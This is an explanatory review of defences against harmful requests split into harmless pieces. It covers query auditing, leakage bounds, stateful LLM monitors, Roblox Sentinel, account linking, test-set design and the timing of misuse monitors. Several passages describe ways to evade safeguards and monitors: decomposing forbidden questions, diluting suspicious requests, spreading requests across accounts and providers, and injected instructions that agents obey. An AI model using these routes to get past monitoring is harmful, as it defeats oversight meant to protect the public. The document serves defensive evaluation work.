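Refusals can reveal secrets too. Suppose a user learns that the highest of three salaries is $90,000, then asks for the highest of the first two. If the auditor refuses only when the true answer would expose the third salary, a refusal reveals that the third person earns $90,000. The auditor must also treat all users as one person, since two of them could compare answers.

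These difficulties were one motive for differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that no single person's data changes them much. The system still has to count questions, because if each answer gets new noise, somebody can repeat a question and average the noise away.

Auditing a chatbot is even harder than auditing a database, which has a definite list of secrets and exact rules for combining answers. A chatbot's users can combine its answers in any way and add what they already know.

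### How much a set of answers gives away

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure this for language models. Take a forbidden question q with a correct answer a\*, and let h be the harmless answers that somebody has collected. Their measure compares that person's confidence in a\* before and after reading h:

leakage = p(a\* | h, q) × log [ p(a\* | h, q) / p(a\* | q) ].

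The logarithm measures how many times more confident the person has become. The factor in front reduces the score if the person is still unsure. For example, a rise in confidence from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first gives a leakage of 1.98 (using natural logarithms) and the second only 0.02.

In the experiments, a small language model took the place of the person, because researchers can read its confidence directly. The test used 744 questions that safety filters had flagged as unsafe. They came from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Splitting the questions leaked more information than a standard jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, and triggered the filters less often.

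Glukhov and colleagues then proposed a limit. A service should ensure that k answers leak at most ε on average, whichever k questions somebody asks and whatever that person believed beforehand, within a stated range of beliefs. If each answer on its own leaks at most ε, then

leakage of k answers ≤ kε + a term for how the answers depend on one another.

When the extra term is zero, leakage adds up. To keep the total leakage from 100 answers below 0.5, the service must then keep each answer's leakage below 0.005. The service also has to know k, and an attacker can increase k by opening more accounts.

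Such a limit makes the service less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues prove that

usefulness of an answer ≤ ε + H + I,

where usefulness is the information an honest user gains. H is what somebody who knew the forbidden answer would still not know about the honest user's question. I is what the response reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question. The bound applies to every forbidden question, so the one with the smallest H + I sets the limit.

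Suppose the forbidden question is how to open a certain lock without a key. A locksmith who asks how the lock works needs almost the same knowledge, so H is close to zero and the service can tell the locksmith very little. A customer who asks what the lock costs loses nothing, because knowing how to open a lock is little help in working out its price.

The operator of a working service can't calculate any of this directly, because they don't know what each user already believes. The measure is more useful for testing, where testers can use a model with known beliefs in place of the attacker.

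### Tests of defences that remember a user

A stateful defence remembers earlier requests, possibly across sessions, and judges them together. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built one of the first tests for such defences, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They found that two Claude models refused fewer than 0.1% of WMDP questions. An attacker has no reason to split up a question that the model will answer, so the researchers needed questions that strong models could answer but would refuse, and that weak models got wrong.

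GPT-4.1 produced 4,800 candidate questions by rewriting WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. Three strong models with few restrictions agreed on the answers to 4,042 of them, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused 1,227 of these. The main test consisted of the only 50 biology questions that two weaker models got wrong in at least four of five runs. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, but stronger models scored higher. Across ten models, the rank correlation between score and general ability in biology was 0.94, compared with 0.11 for the original biology questions.

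Brown and colleagues then measured how many questions an attacker with a weak model could answer by consulting a strong one. The middle column gives the best of four jailbreaks for each model:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Question split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
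| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting made the most difference for GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best, though it still refused about half of the smaller questions. The gain over the first column looks larger than it is, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, while guessing among four options would get about 25% right. With only 50 questions, a score can also move by around seven points by chance, which could explain most of the differences between the last two columns. GPT-5's 32-point gap is too large to be explained this way.

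The detection tests used harmful requests made by splitting the 50 refused questions, and harmless requests made by splitting ordinary WMDP questions. This is a hard test because both kinds of user ask about similar science.

| What the filter read | Filter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.60 |
| One request | Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of the attack | 0.76 |
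| One request | Llama 3 70B | 0.71 |
| A user's most suspicious requests | Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of the attack | 0.79 |
| A user's most suspicious requests | Llama 3 70B | 0.86 |

Memory helped the larger model far more than the smaller one, probably because the larger one was better at finding the connection between requests. Which requests a defence remembers also matters. A defence that kept only a user's latest requests worked when half of them were harmful, but an attacker could push the harmful ones out by asking harmless questions. The defence in the table keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they are. Adding harmless requests still raised its false positive rate considerably.

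*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a system that records what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious each request looked. Experts first list the parts a given harm requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks the parts they supply. The system keeps these marks across sessions and flags the user once they cover a set share of any list. In a test on 336 simulated histories, recall was 44.6% when each session was judged separately and 75.0% when the parts were added up across sessions. Precision was about 95% in both cases.

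Keeping the 20 most suspicious messages did almost as well, with a recall of 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from having any memory across sessions. The list of parts had a clearer advantage when the attacker filled the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, its recall was 66%, compared with 43% for keeping the 20 messages.

The test covered only two kinds of harm, and the system can detect only harms that an expert has already broken down into parts. The ticks also never expire, so a customer with wide interests could collect most of the parts on a list over several years without intending to combine them. A test on short simulated histories wouldn't reveal this.

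### Roblox Sentinel

Roblox uses a similar approach to protect children from grooming, in which an adult gradually gains a child's trust to exploit the child. Each message may be friendly and harmless. Roblox's system, Sentinel, has run since late 2024 and analyses more than six billion chat messages a day in one-minute snapshots.

Sentinel compares each message with two indexes of examples. One contains ordinary chat from users with a long record of good behaviour, and the other contains about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment. The system converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the closer index using cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between two embeddings. In Roblox's example, "Hey, how are you?" matches the ordinary index and "Where are you from?" matches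 the harmful one. A human review follows only if harmful matches form a continuing pattern.

An average would hide a few worrying messages among many ordinary ones, so Sentinel measures the skewness of each user's scores. Skewness is the average of

((score − mean) / standard deviation)³.

Cubing makes scores far from the mean count much more than those near it, and keeps their sign. A few unusually high scores therefore give a large positive result, while scores spread evenly on both sides of the mean cancel out. These are results for 100 messages, using invented scores:

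| Scores | Mean | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered evenly around 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 97 of 0 and 3 of 1 | 0.03 | 5.5 |
| 99 of 0 and 1 of 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 |
| 97 of 0 and 3 of 0.1 | 0.003 | 5.5 |
| 50 of 0 and 50 of 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first two users have the same mean, but only the second has a few messages that stand out. The other rows show why skewness isn't enough on its own. Skewness is highest for a user with one odd message, doesn't depend on how high the unusual scores are, and falls to zero when half the messages look harmful. Roblox says it also flags users whose messages strongly resemble the harmful examples overall, which should catch the last case. It adjusts for how much each user writes, so that users don't look riskier just because more messages produce more matches.

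Trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, investigate the cases that Sentinel flags. In the first half of 2025, the system helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this proactive approach. These figures show that Sentinel finds cases worth reporting, but they don't measure its recall, the share of all real cases that it catches. Roblox also didn't say how many flags its analysts dismissed.

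*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* reports much less favourable results. The researchers recorded about two million messages, as they appeared on screen after filtering, from 105,214 users in four popular games during 2024 and 2025. Roblox had masked text in about 4% of them. The filter often removed explicit words but missed harm that built up over a conversation, including requests for a child's address and attempts to continue on another service. Users also got past the filter by splitting a phrase over several lines.

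The study doesn't measure how common such conversations are. A language model selected which conversations people would read. In a trial on 2,000 labelled conversations, it missed 29% of the unsafe ones, and 69% of those it selected were safe. The researchers read 80 possible grooming conversations and confirmed 54 as grooming.

The two sets of results are compatible because the study measured which messages Roblox masked, while Sentinel leaves messages on screen and alerts analysts to the sender. Sentinel may have flagged some of the 54 conversations, but an outside observer couldn't tell. The study still shows why a filter on single messages needs something like Sentinel as well. Roblox has released Sentinel's code, so researchers could run it on the confirmed conversations and on harmless ones from the same games, although the result would depend on which examples they put in the indexes.

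### Linking accounts

All these defences depend on linking requests that come from the same person. The simplest way is by account name, but an attacker can open another account. Brown and colleagues argue that this takes money and effort, especially if a service verifies identities or payment details, and that switching accounts can itself look unusual. Even so, the operator in Bangladesh had 29 Claude accounts.

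Isak and Dressman suggest links that are harder to change, such as payment cards, devices and internet addresses. The danger is that these can also join strangers. Suppose a harm needs four parts, and each honest user has a 10% chance of having obtained any one of them. If the chances are independent, one user in 10,000 has all four. But if 20 colleagues share an internet address and the service treats them as one person, the chance that the group has all four is

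(1 − 0.9²⁰)⁴ ≈ 0.60.

The service would flag 60% of such offices, although nobody in them had done anything wrong.

A service can also search for related requests without knowing who sent them. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* groups requests from all accounts by meaning. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. This noticeably delays only about 1% of requests. With ten harmless conversations for every attack, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false positive rates between 2.4% and 3.1%. With a hundred harmless conversations per attack, it caught 85% at a false positive rate of 4.3%, compared with 9.0% for a standard monitor at the same recall. A real service probably has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each attack.

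Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They found ways to scatter related requests across groups, and the researchers changed the design in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing one tend to reuse versions of it across accounts.

Sun and colleagues were much more pessimistic, concluding that even a complete record of requests can't show whether three accounts that each ask for one part of a harmful program belong to three strangers or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere.

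They tested eight practical defences on 91 harmful tasks, together with innocent requests for the same parts. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On the main test set, the best defence that stayed within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. Another defence, given perfect information about which part each request supplied, could stop every attack only by blocking 22% of the innocent requests.

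The outcome depended heavily on whether innocent users kept returning under accounts that the service recognised. If they did, an ideal defence could stop attacks by being stricter with new accounts, while blocking only about 0.8% of innocent requests. If innocent users also arrived on new accounts, that figure rose to 17.5%. Even the lower figure held only if the attacker had just one try. Refusals reveal information, as they did in the salary database, and an attacker can use them to learn which requests will pass.

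The two studies differ mainly in their harmless traffic. The more optimistic one used ordinary coding and web sessions, while Sun and colleagues used people asking for exactly the parts the attacker needed. Grouping requests by meaning should therefore help with unusual requests but do little for common ones. For those, Sun and colleagues recommend measures that don't rely on the text, such as verified identities, limits on new accounts, and restrictions on the tools agents may use. These measures also make the service less convenient and less private for honest users.

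### Privacy and retention

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past requests for ones that share a hidden goal. It acknowledges that storing requests for this search raises questions about consent, how long to keep the data and who may read them. It recommends the method for choosing cases to review, not as a complete defence.

Keeping records for only a short time protects users' privacy but makes it easy for an attacker to avoid detection by spacing out requests. If a service deletes its records after 30 days, requests made 31 days apart never appear together. Keeping records longer makes this harder but creates a large store of sensitive conversations that somebody could steal or misuse.

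Isak and Dressman's design would allow a service to store only a list of the parts a user has obtained, which reveals less than whole conversations do. But if the service deletes the text, a flagged user cannot show that a "fake login page" came from a security course. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text only for sessions that added to the list, delete that text sooner than the list, and strictly limit who can read either.

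### Pieces from different companies

An attacker can also get one part from each of several companies, or combine a strong commercial model with a weak one run at home. Each company then sees only some of the requests, however well it links its own accounts. Isak and Dressman expect that attacks would succeed more often if each request went to the model least likely to refuse it, but they did not test this.

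Technology companies already share signals about accounts that break their child safety rules through Lantern, a programme of which Roblox is a founding member. A signal about a known offender is useful to another company even if the offender has done nothing wrong there yet.

Sharing is harder when each company has seen only harmless requests, because none of them has an offender to report. To find the combination, they would have to compare records of ordinary customers, which would raise greater privacy problems than a single company's archive does. There seem to be no published measurements of how many split attacks such sharing would catch. A more limited exchange is easier to justify, in which a company that has confirmed an attack tells the others which accounts, payment details and patterns of requests were involved, so that they can search their own records for the missing parts.

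## Building a test set in which only the arrangement is harmful

A service needs to know whether a wider view, such as linked accounts or extra cameras, helps detect harmful combinations before paying for it. A high test score doesn't prove that it helps, because the filter may be relying on an easier difference between the harmful and harmless cases.

R-Judge is a collection of AI agents' work records labelled safe or unsafe, and the two groups differ in length. Hu and Wang gave a classifier only the length of each record. It reached an AUROC of 0.940, about 96% of the score of a classifier that read the full content, and still scored 0.895 on task areas that were not in its training data. Once the lengths matched, a detector that relied on length fell to 0.500, the score of random guessing. Matching also lowered the score of a filter with a wider view from 0.775 to 0.671, so length explained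 part of its original score.

### A worked example with a small tile map

A valid test set starts with a written rule for what makes the whole harmful. Every piece must pass a harm check on its own, and the harmless cases must use the same pieces in another arrangement, with matching length and style. The tester also keeps at least one way of combining the pieces out of the training data.

Real cases can be very small. PC Gamer's *Epic says it will remove an 'unintended' swastika in Fortnite (Updated)* describes players who were building a dance floor from metal tiles and found a swastika where the corners of four tiles met. The developer, Epic, promised to change the art.

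For a simpler example, suppose that a service bans the letter Z, which stands in here for a real hate symbol. Players place wall tiles (#) on an empty floor (.), and the test set includes these three patterns:

```
Z             Mirror image    Rows reordered

# # # # #     # # # # #       # # # # #
. . . # .     . # . . .       # # # # #
. . # . .     . . # . .       . . . # .
. # . . .     . . . # .       . . # . .
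# # # # #     # # # # #       . # . . .
```

The rule has to define what counts as a Z before anyone collects cases. Here, a map is harmful if some 5-by-5 area, seen from above with north at the top, matches the Z in at least 24 of its 25 cells. The direction matters because a Z turned by 90 degrees is an N. Moving one tile changes two cells, so a Z with one misplaced tile matches in only 23 and falls just outside the rule. Such maps belong in a separate borderline group for people to judge.

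A plain wall tile is obviously harmless alone, but a Fortnite tile carries part of a pattern, so the tester should run the filters for single pieces on it and show it to people who haven't seen the whole. Removing pieces can also confirm that the harm depends on the combination. The Z, for example, becomes two parallel walls without its diagonal. Wang, Cheng and Xie used this kind of check on their split code attacks.

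The mirror image has as many wall tiles as the Z in every row and every column, so counting tiles can't distinguish them. But it leaves a shortcut. The diagonal rises to the right in the Z and falls in the mirror image, so a filter could look at 2-by-2 areas and flag any rising diagonal. The third pattern removes this shortcut, because it has a rising diagonal too. (A mirror image would be a poor control for a swastika, since many people would read both versions as the same symbol.)

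The tester puts each of the three patterns in the same place on the same ordinary map, with the same clear floor around it, so that only the pattern differs. Doing this on 100 background maps gives 100 harmful cases and 200 harmless ones. If testers instead drew the harmful maps themselves and took the harmless ones from players, a filter could learn to tell them apart by an irrelevant detail, such as a wall colour the testers often use.

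A filter that looks at one tile at a time must score 0.5 on this set, because every version of a map contains the same tiles. A higher score would mean the matching had failed. The tester should also check that classifiers trained on details such as file size and creation date each score about 0.5. For monitors that have to find the step where an agent went wrong, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses a similar baseline, a predictor that always outputs the same step regardless of the record.

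Reporting results separately for short and long cases is a weaker remedy than matching cases by length. When *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) split the combined results of several benchmarks this way, the apparent effect of length depended on which benchmarks it included.

Players could also make a Z from red floor tiles, flower beds or gaps in a solid wall. The tester should reserve every case made by at least one of these methods for the final test, and keep all versions of a background map on the same side of the split. This can reveal gaps like the one in Hu and Wang's search for a planted marker, which scored 1.000 on fragments with that marker and 0.500 on fragments with a different marker or none.

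The same approach works for other kinds of content:

| Content | Harmless arrangement of the same pieces | What to match | Methods to hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game level | The same tiles in another pattern | Tile counts, position, background | Coloured floors, gaps in walls |
| Live scene | The same garments distributed differently among the avatars | Number of players, camera, setting | Gestures, shapes traced by walking |
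| Page layout | The same labels with their button styles swapped | Wording, colours, number of elements | Pop-ups, patterns spread over several pages |
| Code | The same functions, files and address, with a public log sent out instead of the passwords | Length, libraries, comments | Encoded text, parts hidden in settings files |

### Scrambled scenes and camera settings

Scrambling the pieces at random is an easier control, and it can show whether a system notices arrangement at all. Lam, Li and Lyu (2026), in *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, tested 19 systems that score how well a picture of a 3D scene matches a written description. They kept the same objects in each scene but moved and turned every one. No system preferred the original to the scrambled version more than 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these systems use CLIP, as some harm filters do, though they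 aren't harm filters themselves.

Scrambling introduces its own shortcut into a harm test. If every harmful map is orderly and every harmless one is a jumble, a filter can succeed by flagging order. The three patterns above avoid this because they all look deliberate.

Lam and colleagues also kept 300 scenes fixed while changing the camera, lighting, image size and wording of the description. For 18 of the 19 systems, at least one of these changes put a different scene generator in first place, but none of the reversals was statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. A test set should therefore specify the camera positions, image size and prompt. Otherwise, a difference between two filters may come from the pictures they received.

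### What evaluations of level generators measure

Game researchers have their own ways of testing programs that create levels automatically, a field known as procedural content generation. Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, set 12 problems, which include making mazes, Super Mario levels and buildings. The benchmark gives each batch of content three percentages:

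- **Quality** is the share that meets the requirements of the problem. If the only requirement is that players can finish a level, and 20 of 100 levels can be finished, quality is 20%.
- **Diversity** is the share that differs enough from the rest of the batch. Two mazes might count as different if their solutions differ by at least five moves.
- **Controllability** is the share that follows a designer's instructions, such as a requested number of enemies.

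None of the 12 problems has a criterion for offensive content. In the building problem, a generator has to use 40 LEGO-like blocks to build a structure higher than 6 units within a space of 7 by 7 by 12 units. An obscene tower like those LEGO Universe's moderators had to reject could get full marks.

Researchers also map a generator's expressive range, the variety of levels it produces. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2025) places each level on a grid by density, the number of tiles that aren't background, and difficulty, the number of tiles with enemies or hazards. The grid shows which combinations the generator produces often, rarely or never. But the Z and its two harmless counterparts each add 13 wall tiles and no hazards, so on the same background all three fall in the same cell.

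*Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) points out that such a map is only as useful as the measures on its axes. A designer could use similarity to the closest banned symbol as one axis. Bazzaz and Cooper also directed their generator towards cells with fewer than ten levels. A tester could do the same to find unusual harmless levels that might cause false alarms.

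A wider search gives the same result. *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024) catalogued the measures used for 86 level generators, from whether players can finish a level to their heart rates, and has no category for offensive content. More recent papers don't measure it either. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) compares playability and diversity, and *RTSGameBench* (2026) adds compute use, human preference and whether the game behaves as requested. *AAAWorld* (2026) collected 11,794 human evaluations of the playability and player experience of generated games.

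No published evaluation seems to measure how often a level generator produces offensive arrangements. The nearest equivalent is Liu and colleagues' scoring system, which rates each generated object separately on whether someone could 3D print it and use it as a weapon.

### Estimating how often a generator fails

To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, a tester can draw random requests from real traffic, generate a level for each and have people check the results. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no violation in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

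p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 samples contain no violations, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A generator with that failure rate would produce about 10,000 violations in ten million levels.

| Random samples, none with a violation | 95% upper limit | Violations this allows in ten million levels |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
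| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers find every violation in the samples. If they miss half, the limit for 3,000 samples doubles to 0.2%. The samples also have to represent real requests, because 3,000 levels generated from ten prompts would be weak evidence about any other prompt.

The same limit applies to tests of filters. Hu and Wang's filter with the key stopped all 50 attacks, but by their slightly stricter calculation, that result is still compatible with attackers succeeding up to 7.1% of the time.

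A sample can also miss whole types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies upper limits on the chance that the next case shows a type nobody has seen yet. A simple estimate of that chance is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of cases. If six types of violation each appeared once in 3,000 levels, the estimate is 6/3,000, or 0.2%. The paper tested these upper limits in 1,000 simulated evaluations of 3,000 sessions each, drawn from a collection in which every failure was already known.

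Checking 300,000 levels by hand is rarely practical. Importance sampling reduces the work by altering the generator so that it fails more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered generator makes a certain banned layout once in 100 levels and the original would make it once in a million, each one found counts as 1/10,000 of a violation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the altered generator may hardly ever produce some failures that the original produces, which makes the estimate unreliable.

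*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) made failures more common in steps and extrapolated back to the original model. It estimated rates near one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled outputs and a scan of unlabelled ones. Direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands of outputs. Both methods were developed for language models and use the model's own probabilities, so a tester who can only send requests to a level generator can't apply them directly.

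Deliberate misuse needs a separate estimate, because attackers choose their requests and can try again after a failure. A tester can give people a list of banned symbols, a fixed number of attempts and the same feedback that a real user would get. The tester should report the share of symbols they produced and how many attempts each one took.

A service that knows roughly how common misuse is can then combine the two rates. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, 20% of those attempts succeed, and one ordinary request in a million produces a violation. Ten million requests would then produce about 200 violations from misuse and ten from ordinary use. A random sample of 3,000 requests would probably include no attempts at misuse.

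### When people disagree about what a shape shows

People disagree about shapes for different reasons, which a single label of "harmful" or "harmless" hides. In *Did you know that a swastika can be seen on a dungeon*, a player called mismis found a swastika in the map of an Ultima dungeon, but only by leaving out the four main rooms and some small cells. Other people could reasonably see no swastika there.

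In other cases, people agree on the shape but not on its meaning. According to WhatCulture's *10 Most Controversial Video Game Levels Ever*, the third dungeon in The Legend of Zelda is shaped like a manji, a Japanese symbol that Western players associated with the Nazis. People also disagree about whether the context makes a symbol acceptable. Inverse's *'Fortnite' Players Accidentally Create a Swastika* mentions a level of Wolfenstein 3D laid out as a series of swastikas, which some people might accept because the player's enemies in that game are Nazis.

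Raters should therefore answer separate questions, starting with an open one about what they see. Unlike Qu and colleagues' raters, they shouldn't know the banned symbol at that point. These invented answers from ten raters show what a record might look like:

| Pattern | Named a Z without a hint | Saw a Z when asked about one | Said it breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Z with one tile moved | 4 | 8 | 5 |
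| Mirror image | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Rows reordered | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A majority vote on the second question would label the first two patterns the same, even though most raters didn't notice a Z in the second pattern until somebody suggested it. The record should also include the exact view each person saw and any background that could affect their answer, such as the country where they grew up. A service in another country could then apply its own rule to the same answers.

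Annotators should also judge separately whether the shape looks deliberate. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), annotators rated a picture's explicitness and apparent intent together. For arrangements, a combined rating could hide accidental harm. Epic, for example, had to change its floor tiles even though nobody had meant to draw a swastika.

Disagreement also affects how to read a filter's errors. In *ScopeBench* (2026), five people judged whether AI agents had stayed within the limits of their task, and all five agreed on 68 of 100 records. An automatic judge matched them on 67 of those 68, and most of its disagreements with the majority were on the other 32. A tester should therefore calculate recall and the false positive rate on the clear cases, and report the filter's scores on the disputed ones separately. For a disputed map, the best result may be a middling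 score that sends it to a person.

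## Measuring whether a filter catches the harm in time

Labeling each case harmful or harmless is enough to test a filter on pictures or finished levels, but a monitor that follows a conversation also has to act at the right moment. If it flags the phishing conversation after the agent has emailed the stolen data to the attacker, the flag is correct but too late to stop the theft. If it flags the opening request to find the company's staff portal, it has no evidence yet and would also stop innocent people who ask for the same thing. Both flags count as successes in recall because the conversation as a whole is harmful.

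### The harm window

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi define the harm window, the stretch of a conversation in which a first flag counts as timely. It depends on three of the agent's messages:

- E is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself.
- O is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's final goal.
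- X is the first tool call at or after O, which carries out that goal.

The window runs from E to X and includes both. It follows the agent's messages because a request does no harm until the agent acts on it. These are the main points in the phishing conversation, with messages numbered from 0:

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says it will search for the staff portal | Too early |
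| 14 | Drafts the phishing email | Too early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email to staff (E) | In time |
| 51 | Logs in with a stolen password | In time |
| 67 | Says it will send the financial data out (O) | In time |
| 68 | Calls the email tool to send the data (X) | In time |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

The window doesn't start with the draft at message 14, because an unsent email does no harm. A flag at message 68 still counts as in time, because the monitor checks a tool call before it runs.

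If t is the first message that the monitor flags, the interval score is the share of harmful conversations in which

E ≤ t ≤ X.

Only the first flag counts, since it would have ended the conversation. Recall is then the sum of the shares of harmful conversations first flagged too early, in the window and too late. In harmless conversations, any flag is a false alarm.

The score gives full credit for a flag anywhere in the window, which can be too generous. By message 67 of the phishing conversation, employees have lost their passwords and the attacker has been inside the portal. A service that wants to prevent those losses should also measure how soon the flag comes after E.

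### How the researchers built and labelled the benchmark

The benchmark has about 6,200 conversation records in four parts:

| Part | Records | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | 1,165 | 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones |
| Padded split tasks | 582 | The harmful tasks with unrelated requests mixed in |
| Refusals | 1,644 | Copies of harmful conversations that end when the agent declines |
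| Injected instructions | 2,828 | 1,881 in which the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a tool's output, and 947 in which it doesn't |

The split tasks come from DecomposedHarm, which supplied only the user's requests. Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4 write the agent's replies, its tool calls and the results of those calls, so no tool actually ran. For the injected instructions, they cut recorded AgentDojo runs shortly after the hidden instruction appeared and had Gemma write the rest.

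Gemma was given the harmful goal when it wrote the split tasks, which could have left clues for the monitors. To test this, the researchers rebuilt 50 harmful conversations without giving Gemma the goal. One monitor flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the new versions, so it probably wasn't relying on such clues. Invented tool results may still differ from real ones in other ways.

DecomposedHarm already had labels for O, and Claude Opus 5 chose E without seeing them. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful split tasks, it found no action that was harmful in itself, so the timing results use the other 1,059. A model from another company relabelled 40 of the records and chose the same message in 27 (67.5%). Most disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. The labels for O also come too late in about 17% of split tasks, often on a repeat of a damaging action, so some late flags may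 count as timely.

The window for catching the harm is typically ten messages long for split tasks but only two for injected instructions, where the agent makes a single harmful commitment.

### Results at a 10% false positive rate

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were language models with different instructions, and three used ready-made safety classifiers. The researchers allowed each one to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. These are the results for four configurations that used Gemma 4:

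| What the monitor does | Split tasks: AUROC | Recall | Interval score | Injected instructions: AUROC | Recall | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 | 0.921 | 0.815 | 0.624 |
| Rates the intention of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 | 0.521 | – | – |
| Rates the agent's latest action, using the history | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.949 |
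| Extracts quotations from the history, then scores them | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The second row shows the sequential monitor in its usual form. On split tasks it had the best AUROC and recall, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 16.6% of harmful conversations. On injected instructions it had no usable threshold, because even the strictest flagged 63% of harmless conversations.

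Nearly all of this monitor's other flags came too early, so the 16.6% doesn't mean that the other attacks succeeded. Late flags made up at most 3% for any of these monitors. Many of the early flags missed the window by a single message, because this monitor also rates the user's requests and often flagged the one just before the agent's first harmful commitment. When the researchers counted only its ratings of the agent's messages, its interval score rose to 0.410, close to the 0.433 of the monitor that judged actions. Most of the difference between the two monitors on split tasks therefore comes from which messages they rate.

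The researchers also read 21 flags that came more than one message too early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or searching for someone's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful but that the labels had marked too late, and one was on an agent reading its own user's mailbox. Many services would want to stop an agent that is drafting a phishing email, but the interval score counts such a flag as too early, so it helps to report a looser version as well. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the best score from 0.495 to 0.633.

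A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the thresholds using the same harmless conversations on which they measured false alarms. A real service has to fix its threshold in advance. They repeated the test this way, setting each threshold on 58 harmless conversations and measuring false alarms on the other 525:

| What the monitor does | Too early | In the window | Too late | Never flagged | False positive rate |
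|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the agent's current message alone | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Rates the intention of the whole conversation | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| Rates the agent's latest action, using the history | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Extracts quotations, then scores them | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The monitor that saw only the current message now had better timing than the one that judged actions with the full history, though it missed five times as many attacks. The interval scores kept the same order when averaged over 500 random choices of the harmless conversations. Extracting quotations first therefore looks like the best option for timing on split tasks, but even the monitor that did this acted in the window in fewer than 40% of cases.

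These records are also fixed, so an attacker can't react to the monitor. The researchers had Gemma reword records that a monitor had caught, with up to five attempts each, but Gemma couldn't change what the agent did. It got at most 5 of 40 past the monitor without removing the harm. Attacks are much harder to catch when the agent is the attacker and can choose its actions. In SLEIGHT-Bench, another 2026 benchmark that Pramod and colleagues cite, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with a 1% false positive rate failed to catch 20 of 40 such attacks even once in ten trials each.

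### Another measure of timing

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures how soon detectors flag coding agents that depart from their task, for example by copying passwords to an outside server. Its early intervention rate is the share of detected cases in which the first flag comes at the first harmful step or within the next three steps. Flags before the first harmful step get no credit.

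The test set had 108 harmful records and 108 harmless versions of the same tasks, all written by language models. A filter with 847 fixed text patterns had a recall of 86% but an early intervention rate of only 23%. Flagging every record at a random step would have given an early intervention rate of 24%. On average, the filter raised its first flag five steps before anything harmful happened, and it flagged 78% of the harmless records. GPT-4.1-mini, which judged each step in context, had a recall of 95%, an early intervention rate of 89% and a false positive rate of 5.6%.

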